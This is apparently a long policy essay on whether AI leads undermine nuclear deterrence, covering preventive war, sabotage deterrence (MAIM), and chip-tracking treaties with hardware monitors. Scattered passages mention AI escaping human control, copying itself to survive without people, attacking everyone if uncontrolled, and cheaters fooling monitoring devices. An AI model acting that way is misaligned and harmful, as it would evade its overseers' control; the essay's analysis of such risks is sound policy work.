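How close to perfect the attack must be is a political question. A common view among academics is that even 10% of the Russian arsenal would do unacceptable damage, so destroying the other 90% achieves little. American governments have long favored damage limitation instead, the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might attack without complete confidence, particularly if war already seemed inevitable. In the earlier deterrence formula, destroying most of an arsenal lowers C, the damage from retaliation, even if it hardly changes q, the chance of any retaliation.

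The defender also needs time to respond. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) are less confident than Fearon that it will have enough. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. AI might find a weakness much sooner. The paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, though it acknowledges that this could start an arms race.

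Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a dangerous gap before the defender adapts. The defender could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not detect better software for analysing existing satellite images. The attacker's armed forces would still need time to turn a discovery into a plan they trusted.

A country with many submarines could probably fall a year or so behind in AI without losing its deterrent. It is much less certain that the deterrent would survive a gap that kept growing for ten years. The country would be safer if it slowed only the development of new frontier models and used its existing ones to look for weaknesses in its own forces. A ban on all AI research, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind, would remove that protection.

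### When a lead provokes an attack

Fear of a disarming attack can be dangerous even if such an attack isn't possible. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a hint of this in exercises about an imagined crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively.

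The choice can be written in the same way as deterrence. Suppose a country thinks there is a chance r that its rival will use AI to destroy it as an independent state. That would cost it L, and a war now would cost it W. Fighting now looks better if

r × L > W

According to Patell and Guest, the country has reason to doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival is about to get one, and that the rival would want to use it in this way. If the country gives each of these conditions a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, then r, the chance that all three hold, is 12.5%. At 60% each, r is about 22%. If losing its independence would be five times as bad as a war, war looks worthwhile when r is above 20%, so a fairly small change in beliefs could change whether the country sees war as worthwhile.

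In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged that a preventive war over advanced AI was unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. This is a problem for conditional restraint, because a country that paused AI development and then resumed it might be attacked just as it began to catch up. Its nuclear weapons would help to deter that attack, though perhaps not covert sabotage of its AI projects.

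Frightened governments may also make their own arsenals more dangerous. They might let junior officers order a launch, or remove steps from the launch procedure so that a cyberattack has less time to interfere. Either change would make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely. In a commentary for LawAI, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that winning the AI race is therefore less attractive than it looks. They reason that the winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and that countries will take great risks to restore deterrence if it fails.

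In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Such defences would also be useful to a country that had chosen to slow down.

### Promising not to use an advantage

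A country leading in AI could try to avoid a preventive war by reassuring its rivals. Patell and Guest call this restraint. The United States would keep developing AI but promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could.

They see two reasons why rivals might not believe the promise. One, the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty that matters today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The other, the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change, since voters may choose a new government or the same leaders may become more ambitious once they have the power.

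Patell and Guest consider several costly signals, which are actions meant to demand more sacrifice than a government planning to break its word would accept. In their model, a promise backed by a future penalty works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and the penalty for breaking the promise is 30. The government would still gain 70 by breaking it. The penalty from public embarrassment is unlikely to be anywhere near 100.

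Spending 30 in advance to show good faith works even less well, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise. An aggressive government would willingly pay it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. It is more promising to have the country put down a deposit that it loses if it attacks. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But a country with overwhelming power might be able to take the chips back, and nobody knows how large a deposit would be enough.

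Foreclosure guarantees, as Patell and Guest call them, would remove the option of attacking altogether. For example, developers might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to. Rivals would have to check every advanced system they knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. Even a harmless-looking system might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

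They also revive Drexler's idea of active shields, here meaning weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. These would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could fool the weapons' sensors. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location.

More ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough on its own. Several together might reassure a rival that was already unsure about the threat, and they might only need to last until the rival caught up.

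A country that lets its rival take the lead would be unwise to depend on such promises from that rival. Its own surviving warheads protect it better, because they impose a huge penalty that the leader can't cancel by changing its mind.

### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons are much less useful for deterring attacks that don't threaten a country's survival. Suppose a nuclear war would do the victim 1,000 units of harm and a cyberattack would do 5. Nobody will believe a threat to answer the cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but forty such attacks would do 200 units of harm. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends studying the stability-instability paradox, a Cold War idea that two countries may feel freer to fight in smaller ways when they are sure that neither can win a nuclear war.

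Even countries without nuclear weapons sometimes attack countries that have them. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) cites Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases as evidence that nuclear threats are becoming less effective against conventional weapons.

Economic pressure has rarely worked against nuclear powers when it threatened something they cared about deeply. By Winter-Levy's estimate, the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they still can't make it give up its arsenal. North Korea is unusual, though, because its government controls what people read and it has little foreign trade to lose. A rival could disrupt more in a democracy with an open internet and an economy that depends on imports.

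Fearon worries less about a war between great powers than about AI helping to turn a society against itself or helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Generous and colleagues add that the victim of an attack may not know whom to punish, especially after a sophisticated cyberattack or the release of a slow-acting germ. They also say that threats might not deter an AI that had escaped human control.

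The best protection against most of these attacks is denial, such as securing networks, stockpiling medicines and keeping spare equipment for power stations. A country that falls far behind in AI may find this difficult, because its defenders would have weaker tools for finding flaws than the attackers. Drexler's warning is more convincing about these attacks than about conquest. A country could keep its independence and its nuclear deterrent and still suffer constant theft, disruption and interference in its politics.

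Countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed. Only nine countries have them, and most NATO members, Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise of defence. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted in 1961 that the United States would trade New York for Paris. A rival with much better AI might give Washington less time to decide, for instance by disabling an ally's defences and seizing territory before American forces could arrive. American troops stationed in the ally's territory make the promise easier to believe, because an attacker would probably have to fight them too. Taiwan has neither a formal promise nor a large garrison from the United States, so it would have more to fear from a Chinese lead in AI than the United States would.

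## Threats of sabotage and verified agreements on AI

A country that slows its own AI work can also try to slow its rivals, either by threatening to sabotage their projects or by agreeing with them on limits that each side verifies. In 1986 Drexler rejected worldwide suppression by force because it would require conquering nuclear powers, but damaging a data centre takes much less than conquering a country. He also thought inspectors could never find forbidden software. That objection looks weaker now that the most capable AI depends on huge data centres full of scarce chips.

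### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a superintelligent AI might attack everyone if its builders couldn't control it, and that builders who could control it might use it to dominate everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that foresaw this wouldn't start one. They think the United States and China already deter each other this way without a treaty.

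They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

- *Espionage.* Spies read the developers' messages and get into their phones and offices.
- *Covert sabotage.* Hackers or insiders steal a model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often.
- *Overt cyberattacks.* Hackers delete code or openly disrupt data centres and the power plants that supply them.
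- *Physical attacks.* Missiles or saboteurs hit the same targets.
- *Wider hostilities.* The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war.

Most kinds of sabotage don't require a frontier AI model. A country that had stopped building such models could still bribe an engineer or fire a missile, so it would keep a deterrent that Drexler's argument leaves out. It would also have no frontier project for its rival to wreck in revenge, although it would have plenty of other things to lose. But if it fell far behind in AI, its hackers might no longer be able to break into the rival's systems. It would then have to choose between doing nothing and physically attacking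 a nuclear power.

### What the threat depends on

A threat of sabotage depends on being able to see the rival's project. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could find out easily enough, since one unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack might expose a company's plans. That is plausible for most companies today, but a state running a secret project would be more careful.

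The attacker also has to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research done entirely without people. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a rival that took three months to confirm what was happening would miss what used to be two and a half years of progress.

A rival may find no obvious moment to sabotage an AI project. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, treats AI's role in building its successors as a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. A rival might see AI's share of the work rise every month and never find a good reason to attack that month rather than the next. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would give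 governments a reason to let in inspectors to prove that a data centre was only serving ordinary customers.

Finally, the data centres have to stay vulnerable to sabotage. A government could bury them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and insiders could still do so afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to agree not to build underground data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

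### Why sabotage deters less than nuclear retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage threatens much less. A government that loses a data centre has lost some money and time, not its cities. Suppose that success is worth V to the government, the project costs K, and rivals have a chance s of stopping it. The project still looks worthwhile if

(1 − s) × V > K

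With invented figures of 100 for V and 20 for K, the threat deters the government only if s is above 80%. In the earlier example of nuclear retaliation, a 9% chance was enough to deter an attack worth the same amount. Rivals could also threaten harm unrelated to AI. If that added a penalty of 80, a 44% chance would be enough, but rivals would then be threatening war, and the government might not believe them.

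Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because training runs are unpredictable and the victim may blame a fault in its own software. This helps the attacker avoid retaliation, but a government that doesn't know it has been attacked has no new reason to stop development. Companies also already lose weeks to failed runs, and a nervous government might wrongly blame a rival for one of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will postpone superintelligence and push governments towards inspection, but they don't expect it to last for decades. Sabotage seems better suited to delaying a determined state by months than to stopping it permanently.

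### Deterrence or a race

Two philosophers compared deterrence and cooperation with simply trying to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They set out the racers' view with these illustrative payoffs, where the first figure in each pair is A's:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
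| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

As with Drexler's payoffs, racing is always the better choice. But the table leaves out the dangers of the race itself, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. Suppose, going beyond their figures, that each country that races adds a danger costing both countries 1.5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

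Racing now makes sense only if the other country races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think no opponent is certain to, and that each country can influence the other's choice. A believable threat of sabotage would help by reducing what a country could gain from racing alone.

For anyone who estimates the danger at below 1, the first table applies, and racing is always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also cautious about deterrence, recommending it only "perhaps" and only if governments design it carefully. Their caution seems right, since sabotage is itself a limited kind of preventive attack.

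### Inspecting chips instead of software

Drexler thought nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because they require rare isotopes and fairly large facilities. Frontier AI now has similar requirements. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 advanced chips, and that a handful of factories make nearly all such chips. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He describes an agreement that would work like this:

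1. Governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing.
2. Each country moves its AI chips, apart from small clusters, into data centres that others can monitor.
3. Devices attached to the chips check that nobody uses them for a forbidden run or tampers with them.
4. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that they go only to monitored data centres.
5. Governments restrict research that would let developers train dangerous models with less computing, or spread the training among many small sites.
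6. Each country lets its rivals check all of this.

People could keep using existing models, but inspectors would have to distinguish using a model from training one, preferably without reading anyone's secrets.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest putting a second processor beside each AI chip to report on its work and enforce agreed limits. Because the United States and China might each fear that the other had built in a secret weakness, each could supply its own version of the processor. The device would lock if the two versions gave different results.

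Aarne and Petrie would also test some finished devices very thoroughly, perhaps one in every 1,000, chosen at random. The chance that they test at least one of a cheater's devices follows the same formula as the chance of a mistaken shot by autonomous weapons, so it rises quickly with the number of devices the cheater has tampered with:

| Devices with tampering | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
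|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If the tests detect tampering, a cheater could hardly get enough altered chips through the factory for a frontier training run. But a cheater who only wanted to copy a finished model might need only one chip, and could tamper with it after delivery.

Barnett says that existing monitoring tools are still prototypes and need to be made able to withstand attacks by states. Until then, governments might have to disconnect their chips from power and let rivals confirm it. That would be easy to check, but it would also stop people from using the models they already had.

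### What inspectors would miss

Most of the computing power of advanced chips is in a fairly small number of large data centres. But some governments might stockpile chips before a treaty began, buy smuggled chips with no proper records, or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could reveal a large hidden site, but probably not many small ones.

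The United States already has trouble tracking its own exports. Rhodium Group describes an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added the company to a list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, only after a scandal made the case public.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. If a dangerous model needs N chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

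N / g^t

For a model that needs 100,000 chips today, with the same training time, this gives:

| Years from now | Chips needed if g is 3 | Chips needed if g is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | fewer than 1 |

The higher rate probably can't continue for that long, but even the lower one would soon make the original limit too generous. So Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months also requires limits on research. Inspectors could interview researchers. Few people can do cutting-edge AI research, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Interviews would be of little use once AI did most of the research.

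Finished models are the hardest to control. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The best openly available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. So Drexler was right that inspectors can't reliably find forbidden software once it exists, but he seems to have been wrong, at least for now, to think that nobody could notice a country making it.

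### How governments could lose the chance

Barnett is worried that the advantages inspectors have today will disappear before governments decide to use them. He classifies the possible setbacks by how hard they would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Governments refuse inspection or won't punish cheating; AI companies gain too much influence; cheaters learn to fool the monitoring devices |
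| Difficult | Untracked chips spread; more countries make advanced chips; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms become more efficient; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; AI learns to copy itself and survive without people |

He admits that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in few places and encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips. They could also start exchanging information about their data centres. None of this would slow AI much today, so a country would lose little by doing it even if its rivals did nothing.

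Barnett's argument counts against Alexander's plan to build a lead and pause only near the end. By then the leader might already have a model that could do AI research by itself, and its rival could not be sure the leader had stopped using it. An early agreement would be easier to check, but governments would have to give up more progress while less certain of the danger.

### Pressure on China to agree

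Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China would reject any slowdown that left it permanently in second place. They want a mutual deal and think the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one, which would restrict what China can buy if it refuses.

Rhodium Group's estimates suggest how strong this pressure might be. If the United States strictly enforced its chip controls, it would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027, rather than 6 times. By 2030 it would have 17 times as much if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly. Under a looser policy, those 2030 figures would be 5 and 3. So the threat is probably strongest in the next year or two, and China can weaken it by making more chips.

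China is already trying to rely less on American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, though he thought it was many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China can also apply pressure. It restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A threat to restrict trade works best alongside an offer to lift the restrictions once China complies. Otherwise Chinese leaders may conclude that the Americans mean to hold China back whatever it agrees to.

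### The talks between Trump and Xi

By early December 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI incidents but had not agreed to limit training. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that in September the United States proposed an alert system to Chinese officials and left chip controls out of the talks. Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments agreed to create an alert channel and hold regular talks on AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

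Three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its chip controls by closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centres. After the meeting, which lasted about an hour, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but there are no known inspections to check it.

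The leaders also reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

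Some people in Beijing seem worried about more than the American lead. The November essay in the party journal Qiushi also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never heard the argument for restraint.

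### A treaty that only one side obeys

Sceptics think any agreement would restrain only the side that kept its word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, judged that the Chinese government was unlikely to make strong commitments on AI safety or keep them. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argued that each side would have to slow down without knowing whether the other already had. He preferred restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. Trump and Xi have agreed on similar measures. These are safe because they require so little, and they do not limit the pace of AI development.

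The Soviet germ programme shows that a government may sign a treaty and then cheat on an enormous scale. Secrets would be harder to keep in the United States than in China, because American employees resign publicly and American companies have outside evaluators. An agreement that depended on leaks would therefore expose American cheating sooner than Chinese cheating. This is a good reason to rely on chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can measure in either country. Amir objects that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor, but this matters less before training, when inspectors can count the chips.

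The agreement would also have to settle in advance what happens when inspectors find something suspicious. Governments have been unwilling to request challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, so inspections of unexplained sites should probably be automatic. If the accused country refused entry for more than a few days, or inspectors confirmed a forbidden run, the other countries could restore trade restrictions and resume training. They might also sabotage the site. Barnett thinks enforcement could require force in extreme cases. A threat against one illegal data centre is easier to believe than a threat against a country's whole AI industry, and a treaty would set the clear threshold that MAIM lacks.

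### How much a cheater could gain

A cheater gains from the time it takes the other country to notice, and also from the time it takes to restart. In months of progress at its old speed, the cheater gains

speed of the hidden project × (time to detect it + time to restart)

Parrack's figures implied that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. A project with 5% of a country's previous computing would therefore run at about 22% of its old speed. Suppose the other country needs three months to restart:

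| Share of computing hidden | Gain if detected after 6 months | Gain if detected after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 5% | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 20% | 4.0 months | 9.4 months |

If the honest country began four months ahead, it would still be level or ahead whenever it detected the cheating within six months. After 18 months, even a hidden project with 5% of the computing would have overtaken it. The honest country could then use its far greater computing to catch up. But if the hidden project had automated its own research, it might be much further ahead than the table shows, and the honest country might not have time to use its extra computing.

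Three months is a guess, since nobody has stopped and restarted a whole frontier industry. If companies were still running existing models on their chips, they could probably switch many of those chips back to training within weeks. A large training run would then take some months to produce a better model. Restarting would take longer if the treaty had required companies to dismantle equipment, or if their researchers had moved to other work.

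A government could shorten the delay in restarting by keeping a team together and a training plan ready. The treaty would have to give its rival the same right, and a rival that could restart quickly could also break the agreement quickly, leaving inspectors less time to give a warning.
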